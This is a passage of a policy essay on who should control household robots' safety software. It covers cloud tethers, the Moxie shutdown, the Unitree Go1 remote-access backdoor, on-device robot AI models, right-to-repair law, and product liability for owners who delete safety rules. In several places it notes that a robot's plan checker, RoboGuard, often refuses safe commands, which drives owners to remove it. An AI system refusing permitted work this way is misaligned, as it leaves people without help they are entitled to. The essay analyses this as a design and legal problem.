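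When Embodied introduced Moxie, it said the robot did 90% of its computing locally, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. That figure may not apply to later versions, but a robot can do most of its processing on board and still lose its main function if it loses its servers.

Embodied sent Moxie an update that let the robot connect to OpenMoxie, a program on a home computer, instead of the company's servers. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, OpenMoxie preserved features such as daily missions and reading activities, but only for owners who had installed the update before the shutdown. The notice to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, warns that there is no customer support and directs people with questions to Reddit. *Rip Moxie*, by Jonas, Tanaka and Su, observes that designers plan the start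 of a relationship between a person and a robot much more carefully than its end.

The replacement also gave owners more control over the robot. Embodied hadn't wanted people "just haphazardly putting content on the robot", but OpenMoxie let owners add features and change how Moxie worked without the company's servers, according to AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*. A failing maker of kitchen robots would similarly have to choose between letting its robots stop working and giving their owners control of the plan checker.

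The maker could avoid that choice by arranging in advance for another organisation to run the checker and setting aside money from each sale to fund it. This seems a good answer to abandonment if the money lasts as long as the robots. But without a legal duty, a company short of cash has a strong incentive to put off paying for it.

### What the server has to see

A server can't check whether a route past a child is safe without knowing where the child is, so the robot has to send out information about the inside of the house, including information about people who never agreed to this. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* raises this objection to Moxie, which had to record what a child said and did and share it with companies such as Google and OpenAI.

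Makers can reply that the robot needn't send everything. Embodied kept camera images on the robot, and said it used a key the parent chose to anonymise whatever went to the cloud. Instead of video, a kitchen robot could send a few words, such as "small person, 60 centimetres from route; pot, hot".

But local software writes those few words. If the owner controls that software, it may leave out a child who is in the kitchen, and the server will approve the plan. Video would be harder to falsify but far more intrusive. The maker therefore has to weigh the household's privacy against having a check that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. A renewable permission avoids most of this conflict, because the server has to check which software the robot is running but needs very little information about the family.

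### Who else can use the connection

People other than the maker may also be able to use the connection. Unitree's Go1 came with an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from the security group AHA!, anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the robot and use it to get into the surrounding network.

Unitree first received a report of a suspected backdoor in December 2023. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later disclosed the flaw in Unitree's newer robots, published their findings on 21 March 2025, and the company revoked the known key within two days. AHA! warned that the problem would return if Unitree issued another key. It advised worried owners to disable the service, so those owners had a safety reason to disconnect their robots from the company's servers.

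A careful maker could build a much narrower connection that can withhold permission but can't send movements. An intruder with a stolen key could then stop the robots but not steer them, though stopping thousands of humanoids at once would still be dangerous if they had no controlled stop. A buyer can't easily tell this kind of connection from one like the Go1's hidden channel, which is a poor model for a safety tether.

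Zittrain worries more about people with a legal right to use the connection. He defines tethered appliances as devices that are easy to use, hard to tinker with, and easy for the vendor to change long after the sale. His main example is a patent case between the television recorder makers TiVo and EchoStar. In 2006 a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable recording within 30 days in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. No court would have sent officers to collect millions of boxes from people's homes, but EchoStar could reach them all with one update because they regularly contacted its servers. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote.

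He expects governments to use such powers more as they become cheaper, for surveillance as well as enforcement. At least once, the FBI had secretly got a carmaker to turn a car's assistance system into a listening device. A household robot also has cameras and can move from room to room.

Someone who wants a tethered plan checker could accept nearly all of this and see it as an advantage, because a regulator who learned that a checker ignored children on the floor could get the fault corrected in every kitchen within days. Zittrain answers that the same central control enforces mistakes just as efficiently, and that it works equally well for governments without independent courts. He describes a US-funded service, meant to help Iranians get round censorship, that blocked every address containing the letters "ass", including the State Department's site for its embassies. A bad rule on a robot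 maker's server would likewise reach all the maker's customers at once, as would the correction.

His argument doesn't fully apply to robots. Calo (2011) notes in *Open Robotics* that robots, unlike computers, can injure people directly. Part of the case against strict enforcement online is that most online harms are milder than physical ones, but a robot handling boiling water could burn someone badly. Calo still favours open robots because he expects them to speed up innovation.

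According to a post on Technology Liberation Front, Zittrain offers a false choice, since tethered and open devices can exist side by side. That is probably true of the market, and it weakens his warning somewhat. It also makes tethering less effective as a safety measure, because an owner who is tired of refusals can buy an open robot.

### What a robot can do without the servers

Owners will keep a robot connected to the maker's servers only if they need something from those servers. In June 2025, Google introduced a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot without a network connection, and tested how much performance a robot loses by working offline. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares this version with Google's flagship model and with the best earlier on-device model. The table gives success rates, some of them approximate.

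| Google's test | Flagship | On-device | Best earlier on-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with new scenes, instructions and movements | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
| Seven manipulation tasks, after fewer than 100 examples | 80% | 68% | 53% |

These are the company's own tests, but if they are roughly right, a robot loses fairly little performance on short tasks by working offline. The cloud version still does better at especially complex reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*.

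A second on-device version followed in July 2026. Google trained both versions on robots that were new to them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that the new version succeeded 53.3% of the time on the SO-101 hobby arm, compared with 6.7% for the old one. On a robot from Dexmate, the rates were 75.6% and 33.3%. That is a lot of progress in a year, but the hobby arm still failed almost half the time, which is too often for a dangerous task like carrying boiling water. Google evaluated the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place.

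Google's on-device robotics model lacks the safety reasoning of the full system. In aggregoctt's *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, Google's Carolina Parada explains that the full system includes a model "that is reasoning about what is safe to do". The on-device model only produces movements, so developers have to add that reasoning themselves. Google DeepMind recommends pairing it with an embodied reasoning model, which interprets the scene and plans the steps.

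Google's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, runs on its servers. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that in the company's tests, the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. This is close to a plan checker in the cloud. But the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A family that relied on the model to protect a child from boiling water would probably be breaking those terms. And if a developer leaves the reasoning model out, the on-device model can still move the arm.

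Google gives its on-device models only to selected partners and testers, so most owners can't use them, but they can download SmolVLA, π₀.₅ or GR00T. The best earlier on-device model did badly in Google's 2025 comparison, but that comparison predates GR00T N1.7, and the newest open models may have closed much of the gap. A local planner may be good enough for moving a pot from the stove to the table, which takes only four steps. But Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes ER 2 directing tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, so an owner who wants a whole room tidied still has a reason to stay connected.

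Open models already let people who build a robot from parts run it without a maker's servers, since the motors accept commands from any computer the builder connects. The owner of a ready-made robot needs control of its motors as well as a replacement for its AI model. If the maker withholds only the model, owners can increasingly get a replacement for free. The maker keeps much more leverage if the motor drives require a permission that it must keep renewing, but it then relies on electronics in the owner's home to enforce that permission, and an owner who breaks the lock on those electronics can run the motors without it.

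## The case for owner control and the right to repair

Locks and cloud tethers both treat the owner as someone to guard against. Supporters of owner control reject that starting point. They want the person who bought the robot to have the last word on every program it runs, including the plan checker. Their argument has four premises:

1. Owners need access to the software to repair the robot, to find out what it does, and to adapt it to the people who live with it.
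2. A lock that keeps owners out also makes it harder for anyone to find the robot's faults.
3. Whoever holds the key to a machine that moves around a home has power over the people in it.
4. The protection that a lock gives to other people isn't worth these losses.

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. The other three are easier to support, but they justify less access than they may seem to.

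### Repairs, audits and unusual households

Suppose the kitchen robot's depth camera fails after five years, and the maker no longer sells that camera. A compatible one is cheap, but the signed plan checker doesn't support it and won't approve any movement. If the owner can install a new driver, the robot can be working again by the evening. Otherwise the family has to throw out the whole robot because of one broken part.

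Owners may also need to adapt a robot to people its maker didn't have in mind. Someone who can't lift their arms might want the robot to feed them, but a factory rule that keeps utensils away from faces would prevent that. Even in ordinary homes the rules will often be wrong, as RoboGuard's refusals of safe commands showed. Outside scrutiny also helps, since independent researchers found the flaws that let strangers take over Unitree's robots.

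These jobs require different kinds of access. An auditor needs to read the checker's code and test it. An owner who replaces a camera needs to install a driver. Only changing the safety rules, such as what may go near a face, conflicts directly with the purpose of a lock. A maker could allow audits and camera repairs and still lock the rules.

### A computer that obeys someone else

In his essay *Lockdown*, the digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012) argues for owner control. The same computer can run a spreadsheet, a game or a program that copies films, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the forbidden ones. A company that wants to forbid something therefore sells an ordinary computer with extra software that monitors the owner and intervenes. Doctorow calls such an appliance "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box", because the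 owner would delete the extra software if possible, so it has to hide or resist removal.

One of his examples is a hidden program that Sony put on 6 million music CDs to interfere with copying. The program made computers misreport which files they contained. Another is a school district near Philadelphia that gave pupils laptops with hidden surveillance software and used it to photograph them thousands of times, including at home and while they slept.

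Doctorow's Guardian article *Why it is not possible to regulate robots* (2014) extended the argument to robots, which he regards as computers that cause physical change. He likes the interlock that stops his blender from running with the lid off, and it has protected his fingers, but he says he could defeat it in about ten minutes with tools from a kitchen drawer. He also welcomes an "are you sure?" prompt before a robot does something stupid. He objects to robots designed to thwart their owners, and calls trying to build one a fool's errand and dangerous.

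Doctorow is right about computers, but his argument applies less strongly to a lock in the motor drive than to the copy protection he had in mind. Even if the drive requires a permit for each movement, the robot's main computer can still run any program. The drive holds a key that the owner can't read, which Doctorow would dislike, but it has no camera or microphone to spy with. His warning about spying applies much more to the plan checker, which has to monitor the room.

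He still wants robots to be regulated, and suggests public reviews of the code, behavioural tests similar to a driving test, conditions set by insurers, and court rulings on bad programming. But reviews and tests mostly cover the robot as the maker sold it, and their results no longer apply if the owner later rewrites the checker.

### Scrutiny and physical bottlenecks

Hugging Face, the company behind LeRobot, published a newer version of the case in June. *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) argues that researchers, regulators and journalists can examine open robots but have to rely on makers' reports about closed ones. Its main precedent is cryptography, where ciphers that experts everywhere had tried to break won out over secret ones. Hugging Face also shares Zittrain's worry about central control, and adds that the floor plans and conversations a closed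 robot records would go to companies by default.

This is a good argument for publishing the plan checker's code, but a weaker one for letting owners change it. A maker could publish every line, invite experts to find faults, and still build the robot to run only the signed version. Remote attestation would let the owner confirm that the robot is running the published version. Banks already use cryptography this way in card terminals, where the ciphers are public but shopkeepers can't rewrite the software. Supporters of owner control can reasonably reply that an owner who finds a fault would still have to wait for the maker to fix it. That could take a long time if the maker stops answering, as researchers say Unitree did.

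Hugging Face also points out that people can download software in seconds but can't download motors, batteries or a factory. It concludes that safety policy should target these physical bottlenecks. In biology, it argues, the most effective controls apply to making genetic sequences, where suppliers can screen and log orders, rather than to publishing research.

That may reassure people who worry about somebody building a fleet of dangerous robots. It does little to protect the child in the kitchen, because the robot's owner already has the motors. But the same principle supports limits on the robot's body. It could even support a lock that the owner can't switch off, though the essay doesn't propose one. Customers who order DNA can't switch off the supplier's screening, and a motor drive that blocks unapproved commands is also a physical bottleneck.

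### Sony and the dancing dog

In an early dispute over a home robot's software, Sony demanded in 2001 that a hobbyist known as AiboPet take down programs he had given away for its robot dog, Aibo. The dog weighed less than two kilograms and had gone on sale in 1999, and the programs taught it new tricks, including disco moves. Sony relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law aimed mainly at people who copy films, music and software. AiboPet had worked out how to get past the encryption on Aibo's software, but according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, he had published neither Sony's decrypted software nor the code he used to defeat the encryption.

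Sony let him restore some of the programs only after Aibo owners protested. The next year, it released free programming tools for the dog. Sony had claimed the right to decide what a toy could do in somebody's living room, and the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

### What US copyright law allows

Section 1201 of US copyright law, added in 1998, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so breaking the lock on a robot's software can be illegal even if the owner copies nothing. But section 1201 doesn't stop an owner from editing a plan checker that has no lock.

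Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024 under a final rule from the U.S. Copyright Office (2024). None of them names robots, so the table lists the closest ones in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, with a reading of what each might mean for a locked plan checker.

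| Software covered | What the exemption allows | Could an owner use it to remove a plan checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in land vehicles, vessels and farm machinery | Diagnosis, repair or modification | Probably not, because a household robot is unlikely to count as a vehicle |
| Programs in devices mainly for consumers | Diagnosis, maintenance or repair | Probably not, if the checker works |
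| Programs in voice assistants | Connecting or removing applications | Perhaps, if the robot counts as a voice assistant |
| Computer programs generally | Good-faith security research | Only for the research |

The exemption for consumer devices is the most obvious fit. When the Office widened it in 2021, 24x7 noted that it still didn't cover all modifications. The rule defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. An owner could therefore fix a checker that had stopped working, but deleting a working one would take the robot further from its specifications.

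The exemption for voice assistants might help an owner more. It covers home or office devices that run many kinds of programs and take instructions mainly by voice, which arguably describes a talking household robot. A court could still decide that a plan checker isn't an application.

An exemption covers only the act of bypassing the lock. Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools made for that purpose, so an owner may have the right to unlock a robot but no lawful way to get the software that does it.

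IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office also refused an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their online services, not from section 1201. That control is a bigger problem for people studying a robot tied to its maker's servers than for those studying an open-weight model they can run at home.

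According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions until October 2030. The one left out covers repairing medical devices. Opponents objected to it, so its supporters have to make their case again. The Office is also considering new or expanded exemptions, including some for repair, and will take comments until 22 March 2027.

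### Tractors and the right to repair

Regulators have paid much more attention to locks on tractors than to locks on robots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and several states sued the tractor maker Deere in January 2025. They alleged that Deere made the only software that could do every electronic repair on its machines and supplied it only to authorised dealers. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, quotes the complaint's allegation that this also steered repairs that were not restricted towards those dealers.

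In July 2026 the parties proposed a ten-year settlement in which Deere does not admit the allegations. Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* reports that the judge still had to approve the order, but that Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime.

The proposed terms are relevant to robots because they cover electronic locks. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), owners and independent repairers must be able to disable and reset electronic locks and security functions, but only for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. The order's standard for repair is a machine that works fully "in accordance with factory specifications". A farmer could therefore turn off a lock to replace a part, but would gain no right to leave it off. Applied to a household robot, the same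 terms would let the owner install the new depth camera but keep the plan checker in place.

Deere agreed to a separate $99 million settlement of claims on behalf of more than 200,000 farmers, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). In 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, the repair campaigner Willie Cade calculates that each farmer would receive about $395, less than a typical 500-acre farm pays for one dealer visit.

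Several US states have repair laws for phones, computers, appliances or farm machines, usually with exceptions for safety or security. New York doesn't require makers to provide passwords or codes that override security features. It also lets them supply a whole assembly instead of a single part if installing the part incorrectly could injure someone. California doesn't require makers to supply tools that disable an owner's anti-theft settings without the owner's permission.

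Colorado's farm equipment law has the most relevant exception, because it bars anyone from permanently switching off a safety warning system, which leaves room to interrupt the system during a repair. None of these laws was written with humanoids in mind, so an owner relying on one might first have to persuade a court that a robot is, for example, electronic equipment. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair Repair Act* (2026), would require makers of digital electronic equipment to give independent repairers documentation and diagnostic information.

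### Europe's repair directive and the GPL

EU member states have had to apply the repair directive, 2024/1799, since 31 July 2026. It requires makers of certain products to repair them for a reasonable price, even after the seller's legal guarantee has ended. It also bans them from using software or hardware to impede repair, unless they have a legitimate and objective reason. A maker might well have such a reason for a lock that keeps a plan checker in place.

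But the directive's repair duty covers only listed products, such as washing machines, phones and vacuum cleaners. The vacuum cleaner entry refers to a 2013 regulation that excludes robot vacuums. Humanoids and robot arms aren't on the original list either, although the European Commission can add products once the EU has set repair requirements for them.

A software licence can give owners more rights than repair law does. TiVo built its television recorders on Linux and published the code, as the licence required, but the recorders would not run any version that an owner had changed. The Free Software Foundation responded in version 3 of its General Public License (GPLv3), published in 2007. A company that sells a household product containing GPLv3 software has to give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version, including any keys. It also can't stop the modified version from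 working just because someone modified it.

If a plan checker contained GPLv3 code, a maker would break the licence by fitting a motor drive that cut the current whenever the owner altered the checker. The duty to let owners install modified versions disappears only if nobody, including the maker, can install them, for example because the program is in read-only memory. A maker could therefore freeze a checker permanently, leaving any bugs unfixed, but it couldn't lock out owners while keeping the power to change the checker itself.

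Makers can avoid this duty by choosing other software. Linux is still under version 2 of the GPL, and LeRobot and openpi use Apache 2.0, which doesn't impose it.

### The people who didn't choose

None of these laws or licences gives the child on the kitchen floor a say. The owner chose to buy the robot and delete the rule about hot liquids, but the child, the visitor and the cleaner agreed to neither. This lack of consent is the main objection to owner control. Ownership is a good reason to leave someone's belongings alone, but a much weaker one when those belongings can scald somebody else.

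Supporters can reply that families already make decisions like this, such as whether to have a gas stove, a large dog or a swimming pool, and that parents often know better than a plan checker where a child is. This argument is fairly persuasive when the child is their own, but less so for a visitor. The law also already limits what people can do with some dangerous household equipment. In Britain, for example, anyone paid to work on a gas boiler has to be on an official register.

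Another reply is that bystanders never consented to the maker's rules either. Visitors have no more say in a company's checker than in one their host has edited, and they can at least talk to the host. That is true, but most visitors would probably care more about whether the robot is safe than about who set its rules. A checker that experts have tested is likely to protect them better than one edited by an owner who was tired of repeated refusals.

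A better reply is that physical limits on the robot give bystanders some protection while leaving the owner free to rewrite any program. The owner may also have to pay for injuries. But neither physical limits nor liability prevents a robot from bringing boiling water near a child.

An owner can misuse a robot just as a company can, because whoever controls a robot with cameras and arms has power over everyone in the home. The owner might be a landlord, or a controlling husband who has the only password, and "owner control" would then leave his wife with no say over the robot.

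### Safety as a reason for commercial locks

Makers have used safety to defend locks that also made them money, which makes it harder to accept locks meant to protect bystanders. In 2015, when the Copyright Office considered letting people repair and modify the software in their vehicles, carmakers and Deere objected partly on safety grounds. The Office granted an exemption but delayed it for a year so that the agencies responsible for vehicle safety and emissions could prepare. In 2025, the FTC accused Deere of using repair restrictions to maintain a monopoly.

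Makers have defended limits on repair by arguing, among other things, that repairs outside their own networks could cause injuries or leave devices insecure. *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC's 2021 report to Congress, found "scant evidence" to support their reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration was more cautious about medical devices in 2018, finding too little evidence to decide whether servicing by outside companies was a widespread danger to public health.

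Both reports deal mainly with people who fix devices. Deleting a working plan checker is different from fixing a device, and neither report shows that it is safe. A manufacturer can profit from a lock and still be right that removing it is dangerous.

A maker that will remove a lock for money, as with the Go1's price lock, has a weak claim to be protecting bystanders. The claim would be much stronger if the maker released the function only to people with suitable training, even if it charged for the course.

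### Opening everything except a safety component

A possible compromise is to let owners read all the robot's code, install any AI model and replace any part except a small safety component. That component would accept only signed software.

A safety controller works well for limiting force and speed. It needs fairly little code and no language model, camera, network connection or information about the owner's family. Its maker could publish the code. Few owners would lose much by leaving the controller unmodified, and those who need a stronger robot, for example to lift someone out of bed, could buy one with different limits and other protection.

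The component works much less well for boiling water. To keep the pot a metre away from people, it needs data on where they are. If that data comes from software the owner can change, the owner can make the software leave out a child. The designer would therefore have to add a protected camera, the software that recognises people and pots, and the safety rules to the component, which would then no longer be small. It would also monitor the room, so Doctorow's worry about spyware would apply, and it would contain the rules that a disabled owner may need to change.

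Even a narrow safety requirement can lead to a broad lock. Doctorow mentions that the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator, had asked whether to require locked computers in software-controlled radios. It later required makers of some Wi-Fi equipment to prevent unauthorised changes to radio settings, partly to protect the weather radar that airports use. It didn't require them to lock the rest of the router, but TP-Link blocked all outside software on some models, probably because that was cheaper than locking only the radio settings. In a 2016 settlement over routers that could exceed their permitted power, the company paid $200,000 and agreed to work on letting customers install outside software again.

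A robot maker would have a similar incentive to lock too much, so somebody else should be able to challenge its decisions. The Deere order is a useful model because Deere must explain itself to the FTC and the states if it gives a new repair tool to more than half its US dealer locations but not to owners. A robot maker could publish a list of everything it has locked and the injury to other people that each lock prevents. A regulator could then reject weak reasons, after hearing from disabled owners and from people who live with robots they don't own. A limit on the arm's speed would pass easily, but to block the replacement depth camera, the maker would have to show that the camera fails to detect children.

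## The case for leaving the machine open and assigning responsibility

Some people would rather leave the robots unlocked. The owner of the kitchen robot could delete the rule about hot liquids, and courts and regulators would deal with the consequences by fining the owner or making someone pay for an injury. Most countries already treat ladders, kitchen knives and chainsaws roughly this way.

Leaving the machine open would let a disabled owner have the robot bring a spoon to their face without asking permission, and nobody would have to hold a signing key. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, so assigning responsibility protects the child only if the prospect of a fine or a claim changes what the owner does beforehand. Most of the relevant law applies to companies rather than individual owners.

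### Calo's selective immunity

In *Open Robotics*, Calo worries that courts will punish makers for what owners do. He calls a robot open if it has no set function, runs software from anyone, and lets its owner swap or add parts. The e-puck, a small Swiss teaching robot, meets all three conditions, while the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the first version of Sony's Aibo met none of them.

If Word freezes and loses a term paper, the user can't sue Microsoft, because American courts confined such claims for financial loss to the terms of the sales contract. That protection doesn't apply when a product injures someone, though the maker of an ordinary machine can still argue that the customer misused or altered it. Calo expects these defences to fail for open robots, because a robot with no set purpose is hard to misuse, and a company that invites owners to modify its robots can't easily blame them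 for doing so. It may also be very hard to tell whether the hardware or one of several programs caused an accident. Investors who expect these problems may fund closed robots instead.

Calo therefore wants Congress to bar lawsuits against makers of open robots over injuries caused by how the owner chose to use the robot, by other people's software, or by changes to the hardware. If third-party gardening software made a robot break a neighbour's fence, the neighbour couldn't sue the robot's maker. The maker would still be liable if the robot was running the maker's own software on unmodified hardware, or if careless design of the robot had caused the damage. Calo models this immunity on the 1996 law that protects websites from claims over what users post and the 2005 law that protects gun makers from most claims over what people do with guns. He sees the immunity as temporary and wouldn't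 extend it to software developers, who usually know what their programs are for.

In an earlier blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, Calo denied that he wanted total immunity. He also suggested protecting makers from claims over harm that their safety features cause. If a plan checker freezes the robot mid-step and the pot spills, a maker without that protection might conclude that selling the robot without a checker would have been legally safer.

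The immunity would probably lead to more open robots, but it would give the child in the kitchen no new protection. Victims could sue the owner but not the defendant with the most money. Calo acknowledges that uncompensated victims could damage the industry as much as lawsuits would.

### A licence for open robots

Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, tried to bind owners through the license terms for open designs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes her draft Ethical Robot License, which divides liability between makers and users. Users would register their robots in a central database and update the entry whenever they modified a robot. They couldn't turn a robot into a weapon, give it the ability to defend itself, or use it for certain police tasks such as interrogation.

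Cooper accepted that people could still break the licence. It could settle whether the maker or the owner pays, but a visitor who never agreed to it could still sue either. The register is more useful, because an injured visitor would need a record of the deleted rule. But an owner who has deleted a safety rule has good reason not to report it. Apache 2.0, the licence for LeRobot and openpi, has no conditions like these.

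### Three injuries in New York

American courts have decided many cases about people who removed guards from machines. Three from the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, are especially useful here, although other states have different rules.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic moulding machine to suit its production, and a worker's hand got caught. The worker won at trial, but the New York Court of Appeals dismissed his claim against the maker because the gate had been safe when the machine left the factory. The claim failed even though the maker could foresee the change and knew exactly what its customer was doing to the gate. The court restated the rule in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), writing that a maker has no duty to design a machine "whose safety features may not be circumvented".

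Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old grocery worker, lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder whose guard had gone missing while the machine was in his employer's possession. The maker, Hobart, knew that customers were removing these guards. A jury put 5% of the blame on Hobart and 95% on the employer, and a second jury then assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that even when *Robinson* rules out a claim about the design, the victim may be able to claim that the maker should have warned people about using the machine without its guard. A federal appeals court upheld the verdicts in 1999.

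The third case involved a grape farmer's post-hole digger, which had a plastic shield over part of its rotating shaft. The shield kept hitting the ground and breaking, and after about four years he took it off and threw it away. A new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he expected it to break as well. In October 2004 he lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, helped steady it. The shaft caught her jacket and severed her right arm.

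The jury awarded her about $8.8 million. It assigned 67% of the blame to the companies that made and sold the digger, 30% to the farmer and 3% to her stepfather. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict because the jury had evidence that the shield was badly designed. The companies had never tested whether it could survive hitting the ground, even though an engineer had seen this happen during field tests. One judge disagreed, pointing out that the digger carried clear warnings and that an intact shield would have prevented the accident. He thought the jury had blamed the companies because they had more money than the farmer.

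### The same rules in the kitchen

If these rules applied to the household robot, the result would depend on why the check was missing.

| What happened | Most relevant case | Likely position of the maker |
|---|---|---|
| The owner deleted a working rule | *Robinson* | Not liable for the design |
| The maker provided a switch that turns the check off | *Lopez v. Precision Papers* | Could be liable for the design |
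| The maker knew that owners were deleting the rule | *Liriano* | Not liable for the design, but possibly for failing to warn |
| The check worked so badly that the owner gave up on it | *Hoover* | A jury might have to decide |

*Lopez*, a 1986 case about a forklift with a removable guard, created an exception for products that makers deliberately build to work without a safety feature. OpenCastor's consent gate, which users can set to "none", is a plausible example. The exception also supports Calo's fear, since an open robot is by definition one its owner may change. A lawyer for the maker would reply that letting people edit the software is different from designing the robot to run without its checker.

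The owner who deletes the hot-liquids rule after forty refusals looks more like the employer in *Robinson* than the farmer. The farmer's shield had already stopped working when he removed it, whereas the rule still detected that the route passed close to a child. But a victim's lawyer could point out that RoboGuard often refuses safe commands and argue that no reasonable maker would expect a family to put up with such a checker.

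A duty to warn has limits too. In *Gian v Cincinnati Inc* (2005), a case before New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, a worker crushed his hand in a metal press after accidentally hitting its foot switch. The switch had changed several times since 1965, and the maker showed that the press had met industry standards and been reasonably safe with the original one. The court therefore dismissed his claim about the design but let him pursue one about warnings. It added that makers needn't warn about open and obvious dangers. The danger of boiling water is obvious, but it is much less obvious to a babysitter that this particular robot no longer checks for children.

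In the digger case, an engineer testifying for Bowers suggested a guard whose removal would stop the machine from working. Supporters of open robots want to avoid essentially this kind of lock. If juries accept such arguments, makers may lock their robots to protect themselves, as Calo predicted.

### What EU law requires of makers

The EU has tried to settle much of this in advance with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, which comes closest to requiring a protected plan checker. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Makers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and intentional corruption. A machine must be able to identify its installed safety software, and it must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software. Its control system must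 be able to keep a log of these interventions, and of the safety software installed, for five years after each upload.

A robot that met these requirements would have something like the tamper-evident log in some lock designs. But the five-year log serves only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the Regulation. An injured visitor would need another legal means of obtaining it.

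It is also unclear whether the Regulation covers household robots, because it excludes domestic appliances that already come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A household humanoid with Wi-Fi might count as one, in which case its maker wouldn't have to provide the log.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs who pays when a product is defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product. People who share open-source software outside a business aren't liable under the Directive, but a company that builds their software into a robot it sells can be liable for the software's defects. A maker that ships a faulty open model therefore can't pass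 the claim on to the volunteers who wrote it.

If an owner deleted a safety rule, the maker would often have a defence. Under the main one, summarised in the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, the maker may escape liability if the defect arose after sale, unless something within the maker's control caused it, such as a software update or the lack of one. Under a recital in the Directive's explanatory introduction, a maker also doesn't consent to an outside component merely by making it technically possible to add one, which should reassure companies that sell open robots.

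Other recitals help the victim. Foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. When a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, courts should consider whether it failed to do so. A lawyer could therefore argue that a checker was defective from the start if its refusals made it predictable that owners would delete it and anyone could do so in seconds. If a defect and the owner's deletion both contributed to the injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and must recover the owner's share separately.

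The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, applies in full from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to provide security updates and protect programs against changes "not authorised by the user". This protection covers tampering by intruders. It doesn't apply when the user deletes a safety rule, so a maker would have to justify a lock against the user under some other law.

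Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on its provider's duties. But amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the few articles that still apply directly to machinery, and the modification rule isn't among them. The Act's requirements might still apply directly to the maker of a household robot that counts as radio equipment rather than machinery.

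### How little of this reaches the owner

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the maker didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Deleting the hot-liquids rule increases a risk, but it may not meet this second condition, since the obvious remedy is to restore the rule.

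Someone who makes a substantial modification normally takes on the maker's duties and has to declare that the machine complies with the law, but the Regulation exempts a non-professional user who modifies their own machine for their own use. A repair shop that deleted the rule for a customer might therefore have to certify the whole robot, while a customer who deleted it at home wouldn't.

The Regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Oddly, this means a hobbyist who builds a kitchen robot from parts could have all of a manufacturer's duties if the robot isn't a domestic appliance, while a neighbour who removes the checker from a ready-made robot has none.

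The product liability Directive applies to products that someone supplies or first uses in the course of a commercial activity, and a parent who edits the robot's rules at home isn't engaged in commercial activity. Summaries of the rules can still give the impression that they apply to private owners. EUbusiness writes that the "company or person" who modifies a product outside the maker's control should be liable, and DataGuidance notes that a manufacturer can be someone who makes a product for their own use.

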